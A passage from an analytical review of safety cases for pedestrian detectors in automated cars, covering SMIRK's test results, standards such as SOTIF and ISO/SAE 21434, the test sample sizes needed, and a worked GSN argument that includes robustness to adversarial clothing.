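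For sensor faults, SMIRK adopts RQ13 with small changes, so its data must include examples of the effects of known system failures. The team's description of how it generated the images lists different pedestrian figures, walking speeds, directions and distances, but no faulty cameras.

### The filter and the construction worker

The verification set has 208,884 images. This table gives the share of pedestrians missed before and after the second network filters the detector's output.

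| Pedestrians | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

When the detector misses the child, the child is nearly always more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. Misses at the edge of the image are more troubling, because a pedestrian who steps out from the side enters the image there. Borg and colleagues record detecting people who are only partly in the image as a known weakness.

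The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for objects such as boxes and cones. It reduced the detector's false positives from 0.21% of images, more than the permitted 0.1%, to 0.015%. Borg and colleagues consider ghost braking harder to control than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can't do much about a car that brakes by itself.

The filter also rejected people, adding 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The three human figures appear about equally often, so the worker should appear in about 29,000 images in that range, and the system missed about 9% of them. The requirement allows a miss rate of 7% within 50 metres, which SMIRK meets on average but apparently not for the worker. The team checked the limit separately only for the child, whom it considered the most difficult case.

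The likely reason is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes like the worker's. Kidd and Spivey similarly found that a Honda CR-V never slowed at night for a mannequin wearing a reflective jacket or strips, although the two systems may fail for different reasons. SMIRK's simulated car did, however, brake in all four of its main test drives with the worker.

The filter also affects the result for consecutive frames. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. The detector alone had such misses in 0.13% of sequences, which meets both limits. With the filter, the figure was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues conclude that all requirements are met.

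The main result still holds in the simulator. In 25 test drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. These tests support a claim about new pedestrian figures on a clear day, but the claim for the worker is weaker than the published conclusion suggests.

SMIRK's safety case explicitly leaves out attacks. Borg and colleagues give security a low priority because SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, and they list adversarial attacks as future work.

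However, the design may make the gap more dangerous, because a pattern could prevent braking by evading the detector or by triggering the filter. The radar would probably still detect a person in adversarial clothing, but SMIRK doesn't brake unless the camera model also detects them. Even if the camera model did, the filter might reject the pattern as unfamiliar. SMIRK then keeps treating the object as an anomaly, whatever later frames contain, and leaves the braking to the driver. Nobody has tested this, and the filter operates only beyond 10 metres, but an argument that the filter protects against strange inputs would have to address this possibility.

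### Templates for other cases

Some researchers have published reusable arguments instead of a safety case for one system. Among the work that Borg and colleagues review, Wozniak and colleagues (2020) provide a GSN-style pattern for machine-learning components and apply it to pedestrian detection. Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) offer a template for reporting neural network details within a safety argument, also with a pedestrian example. Willers and colleagues (2020) list safety concerns about neural networks and argue that there is still no settled way to decide when a case has covered a concern sufficiently.

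A pattern like this can improve an argument's structure, but someone still has to supply the requirements. If they come from a hazard analysis that considers only accidents, the safety case can show that the detector meets every requirement and still not cover attacks.

### Driving models without a separate detector

The safety cases so far have concerned detectors that output boxes. Some newer driving systems instead use a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving actions. These systems may not produce boxes that can be compared with the real pedestrians, in which case there is no miss rate to use in a safety claim.

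*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's self-driving system, AV2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 from an older notation of claims, arguments and evidence. Its main addition is the "defeater", a recorded reason why a claim might be false. Developers must either refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

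Chen and colleagues break the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into at least 150 smaller cases. They divide the vehicle's life into 15 stages, from collecting requirements to updating cars on the road. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, materials, methods and organisation are appropriate, and how anyone has checked this.

The evidence in the published examples is about how a company works. For the claim that suitable people are testing the system, the case provides their résumés and a report on their qualifications. For the claim about monitoring after release, it provides descriptions of the monitoring techniques and an audit report. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how often the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, in fog or in any other condition.

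Security has a larger role here than in SMIRK. The monitoring covers intrusion attempts, and the company must analyse threats, install security patches and pass audits against ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. But most of these measures protect against someone breaking into the car's software, which a person wearing a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern doesn't need to do. A threat analysis could include such shirts, but the published examples contain no claim about them. The examples come from three of the framework's 15 worksheets, so the others may cover this attack.

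A defeater would be a good place to record the problem: "A pedestrian may wear a pattern that keeps the car from braking." The rules of Assurance 2.0 don't allow a team to ignore a defeater once a developer has recorded it, but they can't make anyone record it. The published tables contain no defeaters.

The claim would also have to change, because without a detector an engineer can claim only that the car stops for people wearing printed patterns, not that the system finds them. Supporting that claim takes driving tests or simulation. Checking whether a pattern changes the network's output isn't enough, as *Off the Rails* showed with a random texture.

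*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which also take instructions in ordinary language. Their example, SimLingo, drives in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor. They developed one GSN pattern to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts safe ones. They apply these patterns to nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

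The first pattern covers one kind of hostile input, instructions from a malicious passenger. The car must refuse an instruction to reverse into a pedestrian whether the passenger is malicious or careless. The pattern does not cover clothing, which gives the car no instruction to refuse. Robustness to clothing would belong under another of SimLingo's goals, that it processes information from the camera properly, but "properly" is as vague as "sufficiently robust" was in 2018.

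In a context box of SimLingo's safety case, Yu and colleagues state that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. This is a sensible assumption for traffic in a simulator, but a person who dresses to deceive the model is not behaving randomly. On a strict reading, that person would fall outside the context in which they claim SimLingo is safe.

### Whether safety cases usually leave attacks open

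SimLingo's patterns concern instructions, so they can't be compared directly with the other four cases, which treat robustness as follows.

| Case | Accidental causes | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch outline (2018) | Left undeveloped | Left undeveloped: tests proposed but not run |
| Gauerhof and colleagues (2020) | Recorded as unmet or impossible to assess | Recorded as unmet, in the assessment of RQ13 |
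| SMIRK (2022) | New figures: supported by tests in simulation, with doubts about the worker. Weather and dirt: narrowed by the operating domain | Out of scope |
| Wayve examples (2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, apart from general cybersecurity |

None of the four safety cases contains evidence that a detector or a car withstands deliberate attacks. But four cases are too few to show that safety cases usually lack this evidence. Even if they were a random sample of independent cases, the true share without it could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence.

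The four cases aren't independent of each other. Gauerhof led the first two, and SMIRK adapts its requirements from the second. AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK, comes from the York group that helped write the 2020 case. The sample also leaves out KI Absicherung, a large German project on safety arguments for pedestrian detection, and any cases that car makers have kept private. All four cases left the question of attacks open, and only the 2020 case recorded the missing tests as a reason why a requirement was not met.

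## Why robustness to attack was left unproved

Borg and colleagues left attacks out of SMIRK's safety case because SOTIF excludes them. Safety engineers could give other reasons. The available evidence may be too weak to support a claim about attacks, nobody has agreed how often attacks happen or what result would count as a pass, and new attacks keep appearing after a car goes on sale. These reasons help explain why nobody has proved the claim, but they are much weaker reasons for omitting it from a safety case, because an engineer can include it as an undeveloped goal without any evidence and so show the reader what is missing.

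### What SOTIF excludes

SOTIF was still a candidate standard when Borg and colleagues wrote about it. The published version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes "cybersecurity threats". It also excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention.

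ISO also lists the causes of hazardous events and names the standards that cover each one. Four of the entries could apply to adversarial clothing. (ISO 26262 is the standard on faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems.)

| Cause of the hazardous event | Covered by |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | SOTIF |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | SOTIF, ISO 26262 |
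| Impact from the vehicle's surroundings, such as other users or weather | SOTIF, ISO 26262 and others |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Suppose three people cross the same road in the same patterned shirt. One wants to make a car fail, another wants to avoid shop cameras, and the third bought the shirt second-hand for its colours. The car's camera records much the same image each time, and the detector misses all three.

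The third person is clearly within SOTIF's scope. Their clothing is part of the car's surroundings and exposes an insufficiency in the detector, as reflective strips did in Kidd and Spivey's track tests. The second person is probably also in scope, because they don't mean to affect the car. Only the first person is attacking the car, so Borg and colleagues' reason applies only to them. A safety case that follows SOTIF can leave out the attacker, but it must still cover the shirt if people are likely to wear it within the ODD.

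### Newer standards for AI in cars

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends SOTIF and ISO 26262 to AI components. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Its scope doesn't mention attacks, and it has no clause devoted to them. But a detector that misses a pedestrian has an insufficient output whatever the cause, so the scope doesn't exclude misses caused by adversarial clothing.

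Attacks are more likely to be left out during the hazard analysis, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the other standards. An engineer who applies ISO/PAS 8800 works from hazards that someone else has already identified. If that person followed SOTIF and left out attacks, the requirements for the detector won't cover them either.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), comes closer to the subject. ISO lists "connections to cybersecurity concerns" among the main changes from the previous version, and one clause covers cybersecurity monitoring once the car is in use. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Its draft title was "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", according to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023), but the published title mentions only safety. This change fits the general habit of leaving attacks to cybersecurity documents, though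 it doesn't show that the editors removed anything about them.

ISO has marked all three documents for revision, including ISO/TS 5083 in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. The revisions could settle which standard covers patterns that a pedestrian wears.

### Whether a shirt is a cybersecurity matter

SOTIF sends attacks to ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434. Much of that standard concerns how a company manages security, but its definitions are broad enough to test against a printed shirt:

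- An attack is a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat. Designing and wearing the shirt would qualify.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can exploit, and a weakness can be any "characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". The detector's response to the pattern is such a characteristic.
- A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user. Pedestrians count as road users, so a collision with the wearer qualifies.

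None of these definitions requires the attacker to touch the car or break into its software, but a threat must also compromise a "cybersecurity property", such as the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something valuable. The definitions leave unclear whether the shirt does this. The better reading is probably that it damages the integrity of the detector's output, since the car now has a false account of who is on the road. But a company could argue that nothing has been compromised, because the camera records the scene accurately and the software runs as built.

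Several organisations do treat such attacks as a cybersecurity matter. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers adversarial examples and physical attacks in a report on AI in autonomous driving. According to IBM's *Evasion attack risk for AI*, the agency warned that an attack could make a car's AI "blind" to pedestrians. Applied Intuition, which sells vehicle software, includes adversarial inputs among the cyber risks to modern cars in its article *ISO/SAE 21434*. HORIBA, which makes vehicle test equipment, points out in its technical journal that attackers no longer need direct access to a vehicle, because they can mislead its sensors with stickers on road signs. These opinions show that the broad reading is common, but manufacturers don't have to follow them.

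The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a new type of vehicle. Manufacturers must assess a long list of threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and the authority must refuse approval if they haven't done a full risk assessment. One listed threat is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", but it appears under threats to the car's external connectivity, so it fits adversarial patches on clothing poorly.

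The wording about any other relevant risk is a better basis for including the shirt. UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or individual, and the shirt meets that definition. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats" without explaining what makes a threat a cyber threat.

In practice, the safety and security teams can both leave the shirt out. The safety team excludes it because it is an attack, while the security team concentrates on software, networks and physical ports. The published examples for Wayve's system show how this might happen, because the security measures they describe mostly guard against break-ins.

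A safety case can reasonably exclude attacks if another document covers them. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a suitable one, the cybersecurity case, which is a structured argument that the security risks are not unreasonable. The safety case could state that it relies on the cybersecurity case for attacks using printed patterns, and a reviewer could then check that the cybersecurity case covers them.

### Burton and colleagues' four questions

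Even if everyone agreed on who should make the argument, it would need evidence. Burton and colleagues describe what evidence has to achieve by adding a step to their probabilistic claim. Let S be a sample of inputs and E(S) a measured result, such as the share of tests the detector passes. Then the evidence supports the claim if

E(S) > target implies P( G holds, given that the input meets A ) > p

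A good enough test result must imply good enough performance on the road. Burton and colleagues break the justification for this into four questions, which they apply to ordinary test images and to a mathematical analysis of small disturbances. The analysis, which Huang and colleagues published in 2017, searches exhaustively for disturbances that would change the model's answer for a particular image.

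| Question | Ordinary test images | Analysis of small disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Can the sample reveal the relevant faults? | Shows overall performance, but can miss systematic faults and is poorly suited to robustness | Yes, for the kinds of disturbance that the analyst specifies |
| Does the measure track performance on the road? | Yes for realistic inputs, if the test conditions match those in the car | Unclear, because it rests on assumptions about the network's features and the size of the disturbance |
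| Is the sample representative? | Probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare, critical cases | Complete around each image, but depends heavily on the choice of images |
| Do the results extend to all inputs? | Only as far as the size and spread of the data allow | No clear method |

To illustrate the first question, Burton and colleagues examined a small network trained on CityPersons. They picked out ten internal features that respond mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian. These features were active 80% to 85% of the time when the lower half was visible and 5% to 25% of the time when they covered it. They conclude that a test set may not reveal such a dependence on one part of the body.

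The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team chose the features because they respond to legs, so they would naturally respond less when the legs are hidden. The experiment also doesn't measure how many more people the detector missed, and in the team's example image, the detector still finds a woman whose lower half is covered. But the general point is sound. A score doesn't show which features a detector relies on, and an attacker's optimisation can exploit those features even if the attacker doesn't know what they are.

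The second question depends on the claim. Burton and colleagues treat resistance to small disturbances as indirect evidence of ordinary performance, so they need to know whether the two go together. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* later found no correlation between resistance to attack and resistance to corruption, which supports their doubts. If the claim is about attacks, an engineer needs to show that the analysis covers the disturbance an attacker would use, and doesn't need that correlation. An analysis of faint noise doesn't cover adversarial clothing, but a certificate for patches can if the pattern is within the size limit.

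The other two questions also have better answers now than in 2019. Suppose an engineer randomly selects 300 pedestrians from recordings that represent the ODD and obtains a certificate for every one. If the 300 are independent, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of pedestrians in the ODD could receive the same certificate. The proof covers all the patterns, so sampling is needed only to cover the scenes. Representative recordings are hard to collect, but claims about fog need them too.

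So a method for extending the results does exist, but its certificates seldom succeed. On driving images, ObjectSeeker's proof covered only about one object in ten when the patch could be on the object. An engineer would have some excuse for leaving the claim blank if no method existed, but a certified recall of 10% is a result, although a bad one, and the safety case should include it.

Without a certificate, the last question is much harder to answer for attacks than for accidents. SOTIF also deals with unknown causes of failure, but a manufacturer can use test driving to estimate an upper limit on their rate. For example, if the test cars drive a million kilometres without an unexplained miss, and future roads and weather are similar, such misses probably occur no more than about three times per million kilometres. This driving gives no limit on misses caused by an adversarial pattern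 that somebody designs later.

Parts of this framework are already in the standards. Burton and colleagues used "assurance claim points" to mark where an argument needs extra justification, and the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex section on using them. An engineer could attach one to the evidence about attacks and write down which of the four questions remains unanswered.

### No frequency and no pass mark

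An engineer can weight the miss rate in fog by how often fog occurs. To do the same for adversarial clothing, suppose a detector misses 2% of people in ordinary clothes and 80% of people in a hiding pattern, and that a share s of pedestrians wears one:

overall miss rate = (1 − s) × 2% + s × 80%

The overall miss rate rises from 2% to 2.0008% if one pedestrian in 100,000 wears the adversarial pattern, and to 2.08% if one in 1,000 does. On these figures, a manufacturer with a limited budget would do better to work on detection in fog.

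But nobody knows s, and it could change quickly. A city's weather varies around a long-term average that can be established from records, whereas the number of people wearing a particular shirt could jump after a popular video shows that it works. An attacker can also choose the street, the time and the model of car, so the average over all pedestrians is a poor guide to the risk in that situation.

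ISO/SAE express risk through an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easily somebody could carry it out, so an engineer can assess risk without knowing how many attacks will happen. For example, printing a published pattern is easy, but making one that works on a manufacturer's secret detector is harder, though patterns made for one model often work on related models. The assessment helps engineers decide which risks to treat first, but it doesn't show what share of people wearing such patterns a detector must find.

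No standard supplies that number, and the gap extends beyond attacks. In ISO/PAS 8800, ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Regulators have taken a similar approach to automated driving. A UN forum approved the first global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A record of the forum's March session, available on GlobalAutoRegs, says the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. One of the resulting texts, a UN Regulation, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless objections stop it within six months of the official notice.

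Manufacturers therefore have to choose and defend many of their own limits. Borg and colleagues did this for SMIRK's miss rate, and could have set a limit for people in patterned clothing in the same way. Gauerhof and colleagues tested their detector without a limit, so the lack of an agreed one can't explain why neither team measured the effect of an attack.

A requirement can also be written without knowing how often people wear adversarial patterns, if it assumes that somebody is wearing one. The US braking rule similarly requires a car to stop for a mannequin that steps out from behind an obstruction, however rarely that happens to a particular driver. Frequency matters more when a manufacturer decides how demanding the requirement should be and how much to spend on meeting it.

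### New attacks after the car goes on sale

Cars stay on the road for many years, and attacks improve in the meantime. Against YOLOv5, the 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage in digital tests, while the AdvTiles clothing of 2026 nearly always worked. A manufacturer that had tested this detector only with the 2019 patch and concluded that people couldn't hide from it would have been badly wrong, even if the car hadn't changed. A claim limited to small patches would be less affected, because the clothing also covers more of the body.

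This is a strong objection to relying on failed attacks, but it does not apply equally to all evidence. A claim that no pattern within a threat model can hide a given pedestrian is either true or false when the car leaves the factory, and that doesn't change unless the detector or the threat model does. New attacks can only reveal that the claim was already false. If the manufacturer has a valid certificate, the claim is true and no new attack can refute it.

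Existing rules and standards already provide for updating evidence that does age. UNECE rules require manufacturers to monitor cars already on the road for new attacks, check whether their protective measures still work, and report the results to the authority at least once a year. The certificate for a manufacturer's security management lasts no more than three years, and the authority can withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on regularly re-evaluating the safety argument, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of vulnerabilities until the manufacturer ends its security support.

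A safety case could therefore contain a dated claim, such as "On 1 December 2026 the detector withstood these patterns under these conditions." The manufacturer would have to repeat the tests when researchers publish a stronger pattern and after each update of the detector, because the new version may be vulnerable to patterns that the old one withstood. A small research team might reasonably decide against this continuing work, but a company that sells cars has to maintain its software anyway.

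UNECE expects manufacturers to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, but a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the detector leaves little evidence in them. If the detector returns no box, its log looks the same as one from an empty street. A car with LiDAR might record that its sensors disagreed. In a car with only cameras, the best clue might be that the driver braked hard when the system had detected nobody. Manufacturers would therefore probably learn of a new pattern sooner from published research than from their own cars.

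### Whether anyone would wear the pattern

The best argument for giving attacks a low priority is that few people have a reason to carry one out. Someone who wants to cause a crash can throw a stone from a bridge, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wears an adversarial shirt in front of a car is the person most likely to be hurt. Attacks with such shirts are therefore likely to be rare, which is a fair reason to spend more on robustness to rain and darkness.

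The argument is weaker when the attacker and the wearer are different people. An attacker could sell or give away shirts without telling anyone what the pattern does. This would be an unreliable way to harm one chosen person, but it could reach many people at little cost. A pattern may also work on every car that uses the same detector, whereas a stone endangers one car at a time. A manufacturer with millions of identical detectors on the road therefore has more reason to worry about this than the developer of a small test fleet.

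The more likely wearers of adversarial clothing have no interest in cars. Someone who wears it to avoid being filmed at a protest still has to cross the road on the way home. The Italian fashion company Cap_able, for example, has marketed knitwear with patterns meant to confuse recognition software. Once such clothing is on sale, a car manufacturer can foresee that some pedestrians will wear it, and can no longer rely on the objection about motives.

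These wearers would usually face less danger than the highest attack success rates suggest. Designers of anti-surveillance patterns have no particular reason to test them on a car's detector, and it is hard to predict whether a pattern that fools one family of detectors will fool another. Some anti-surveillance products target face recognition, which a car doesn't need in order to brake. Many patterns also lose their effect beyond a few metres.

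Manufacturers could measure the remaining danger by buying the garments, putting them on mannequins and repeating the track tests that Kidd and Spivey ran with reflective clothing. These tests would provide little evidence about robustness to a determined attacker, but they would cover the patterns that pedestrians can currently buy, and nothing in SOTIF justifies leaving those patterns out.

Crash records are unlikely to show how often adversarial patterns on clothing cause collisions. To attribute a collision to a pattern, an investigator would have to suspect the clothing, obtain the detector's output from the seconds before impact, and repeat the vehicle's approach with a mannequin in plain clothes. Few would have a reason to do this after a crash at night or in heavy traffic, when there are more familiar explanations for a missed pedestrian. A lack of recorded cases would therefore be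 only weak evidence that such collisions don't happen.

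## Which limited claims the evidence can support

A safety case for a pedestrian detector has to rely mainly on tests. A test can settle a claim only if the claim includes the conditions it covers and a limit that the result could exceed. One such claim is that the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians when visibility is 150 metres.

### Attaching each requirement to named conditions

The camera-fault tables of Shahbeigi and colleagues are one way to write such claims. The method starts from thirty known faults, called noise factors. Experts keep those that matter for the task and give each two or three states. They also note which faults occur together, such as a vibrating mount and a misplaced sensor, and remove combinations that make no sense.

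The number of rows in a table comes from multiplying the numbers of states. For the five manufacturing faults,

2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 rows

The tables for ageing, use, environment and interaction with the car have 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows and bring the total to 252. Taking one row from each table gives about 80.6 million combinations.

Shahbeigi and colleagues tie each performance requirement to table rows instead of writing separate requirements for robustness. This is much better than a requirement covering "all situations within the ODD", because if the detector fails with a scratched lens, the engineer knows which claim to withdraw and can keep the others.

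The tables need additions before they could support a whole safety case. The environmental faults they cover are an overloaded sensor, extreme temperature and low light, but not fog or rain. They also omit irregular faults, such as reflections that create a ghost image of an object.

The yes-or-no entry for malicious attacks is "true" in half of the 80.6 million combinations, but it sets no limits on the attacker. The entry should instead be a threat model, such as "one printed square up to 24 cm wide, worn on the chest, by someone with full access to the detector".

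### How many encounters a claim needs

If a detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is

(1 − p)^n

A detector with a 1% miss rate has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. A detector with a higher miss rate would do so even less often. So 300 encounters without a miss support a true miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A single miss raises that limit to about 1.6%. To allow one miss and still claim 1%, an engineer would have to plan for 473 encounters from the start.

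An encounter here means one approach to one pedestrian, however many frames it contains. The result applies only to the condition the engineer sampled, so 300 encounters in haze support no claim about thick fog.

At 300 encounters each, covering the 252 rows would take 75,600 encounters, which a large manufacturer could perhaps manage, but covering all 80.6 million combinations would take about 24 billion.

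Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They estimate a failure rate as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

In one example, testers re-enact a vehicle partly blocking the lane 1,000 times, and one sensor never misses it. The formula gives a failure rate of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, which is an average over all the rates that could have produced this result, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. The 95% upper limit is 0.3%, and this is the figure to use for a claim that the failure rate is "at most" some value.

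The example also shows how testers can get a representative sample on a test track. They draw the speeds, angles and positions at random from a distribution that BMW's team fitted to data from customers' cars. Repeating one convenient set-up three hundred times would support a claim about that set-up only.

### From single frames to sequences

Several requirements in published safety cases apply to single frames, although a car brakes for a person it has detected over several frames. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues limit the single-frame miss rate to 7% within 50 metres, and allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 metres.

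A detector can meet the 7% limit and still exceed the 1%, even over the same range. At a miss rate of 7%, a sequence of five frames contains 0.35 misses on average. How many sequences contain two or more depends on how the misses fall:

| Pattern of misses | Sequences with two or more misses |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a sequence | 0% |
| Independent | 4.2% |
| Always all five frames of a sequence | 7% |
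| Always exactly two in a sequence | 17.5% |

The figure for independent misses is

1 − 0.93^5 − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93^4 ≈ 4.2%

and 17.5% is the highest possible, because each failed sequence uses up at least two of the misses. To keep failed sequences below 1% with independent misses, the detector would need a frame miss rate of about 3.3%. Without any assumption about how misses fall, it would need 0.4%.

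It is usually a poor assumption that a detector's misses are independent. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on features that last, such as its distance or, for LiDAR, a black surface that absorbs the laser light. In the paper's example, after several misses in a row, the chance that a tracked object is still there falls to 11% if misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, but is 87.5% if the cause of a miss tends to persist. A tracker that assumes independence could therefore stop tracking a car or a person that hasn't moved.

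Clothing can make misses cluster even more. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) tracked a detector's confidence over a 327-frame walk. Confidence stayed near zero throughout with the paper's own pattern, but swung between low and high with earlier patterns. Such long gaps are more dangerous than scattered misses. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions depended far more on the length of the gaps than on the share of frames with a detection.

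If a detector misses a person wearing a certain pattern in 80% of frames, more than 99% of that person's five-frame sequences break SMIRK's limit, even if the misses are independent. An average over all pedestrians would not show this, so a claim about people in such clothes needs a separate test, which should count whole encounters.

### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

Some claims about weather can already come with a mathematical guarantee. Taylor and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and choose its confidence threshold with a method called conformal risk control. Their version has four steps:

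1. Collect labelled images for one kind of weather.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of objects the detector misses in each image, and average these shares over the images. Call the average R.
3. Choose the highest threshold that keeps the corrected average, (n × R + 1) / (n + 1), within the permitted share of misses, where n is the number of images.
4. Repeat this separately for every other kind of weather.

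The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next, unseen image, with the worst-case assumption that the detector misses everything in it. With 128 fog images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.4%. The correction matters more for strict limits. Claiming an average of at most 1% would require at least 99 images, even if the detector missed nothing in them.

Taylor and colleagues tested separate thresholds for each condition with YOLOv8x, setting a limit of 20% on the average share of missed objects. On DAWN's real photographs, these thresholds kept the average between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four, the share missed in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. On BDD100K, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night with a threshold chosen on clear days, and separate thresholds brought this within the limit.

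However, the separate thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image on DAWN and 43 to 117 per image on the night images. A car could not brake for all of those, so a later filter would have to remove nearly all of them. That filter might also remove pedestrians, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker.

Lowering the threshold also can't recover people for whom the detector returns no box. YOLOv8x never found 11% to 18% of the objects at any threshold it used, so no choice of threshold could support a 5% limit on misses.

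Taylor and colleagues are developing an alternative in which the engineer states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. In DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the estimates were too low. Taylor and colleagues plan to provide a guarantee on misses for this version but have not yet done so.

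The existing guarantee of "at most 20% missed" holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so some sets will yield a threshold that misses more. It also counts vehicles and cyclists together with pedestrians. If an image shows nine vehicles and one pedestrian, the detector can miss the pedestrian and one vehicle and still miss only 20% of the objects.

The guarantee also requires the calibration images and future images to be interchangeable, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Fog on other roads, or denser fog next winter, breaks this assumption. An adversarial shirt also breaks it, because its designer chose the pattern for its effect on the detector. The car must also identify the current weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't detect fog reliably.

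With those limits, the evidence supports a claim like this: "On images that resemble DAWN's fog photographs, YOLOv8x at this threshold misses at most 20% of road users on average." A 20% miss rate would be too high for most safety cases, but the same method would work for a better detector and a stricter limit.

### A worked argument in GSN

Suppose a car drives itself by day in a city at up to 30 km/h. An encounter starts when the pedestrian is 40 metres away and ends at 22 metres, the braking distance given by Feifel and colleagues. At 30 km/h and ten frames per second, it lasts about 21 frames. The encounter fails if the detector misses the pedestrian in more than one of any five consecutive frames. A box counts as a detection if its IoU is above 0.5 and its score is above the threshold the car uses.

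The top of the argument has four elements:

- Goal 1: Within the ODD, the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough for the car to brake.
- Context 1: The ODD, as described above.
- Context 2: The definition of a failed encounter.
- Strategy 1, supporting Goal 1: Argument over the conditions that could hide a pedestrian.

The strategy has eight sub-goals. Goals 2 to 7 each require that at most 1% of encounters fail, with 95% confidence. The 1% is only an example, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own figure from the risk of a collision. Goal 8 requires certificates for at least 99% of encounters, also with 95% confidence.

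| Sub-goal | Context | Evidence needed | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Ordinary conditions | Clear air, clean camera, ordinary clothes | 300 encounters without a failure | Future streets and people resemble the recorded ones |
| 3. Fog | Measured visibility of 150 to 300 metres | 300 encounters in real fog, on many different days | Future fog resembles the recorded fog |
| 4. Sensor noise | Noise up to the highest level measured in this camera by day | The recordings for Goal 2 with noise added | Added noise affects the detector as real noise does |
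| 5. Blur | Smear of up to 4 pixels | The recordings for Goal 2 with blur added | The car never causes heavier blur at these speeds |
| 6. Lens wear | Scratches on up to 1% of the lens area | 300 encounters filmed through lenses from used cars | Inspections catch lenses in worse condition |
| 7. Named patterns | Ten listed garments | 300 encounters for each garment | Copies on the street match the tested garments |
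| 8. Small patches | One square patch of any design, up to 1% of the image | Certificates for 300 randomly chosen encounters | Nobody wears a second patch, and any box that touches the person is enough for braking |
| 9. Any printed clothing (undeveloped) | An attacker who knows the detector and can cover the whole body | None yet | Not applicable |

Goal 3 is expensive because it needs recordings in real fog. Fog with a visibility of 150 metres is about as dense as the thickest setting of Foggy Cityscapes, so synthetic images could help find weaknesses beforehand. They can't replace the recordings, because improvements on synthetic weather have carried over only slightly to real images. The public fog photographs can't replace them either, because they are separate images rather than recordings of complete approaches.

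Goals 4 and 5 are much easier to test, since software can add the noise and blur. The limits on both should come from measurements on the actual camera. Current detectors would probably fail under heavy noise, since even GIFT lost most of its clean score under Gaussian noise.

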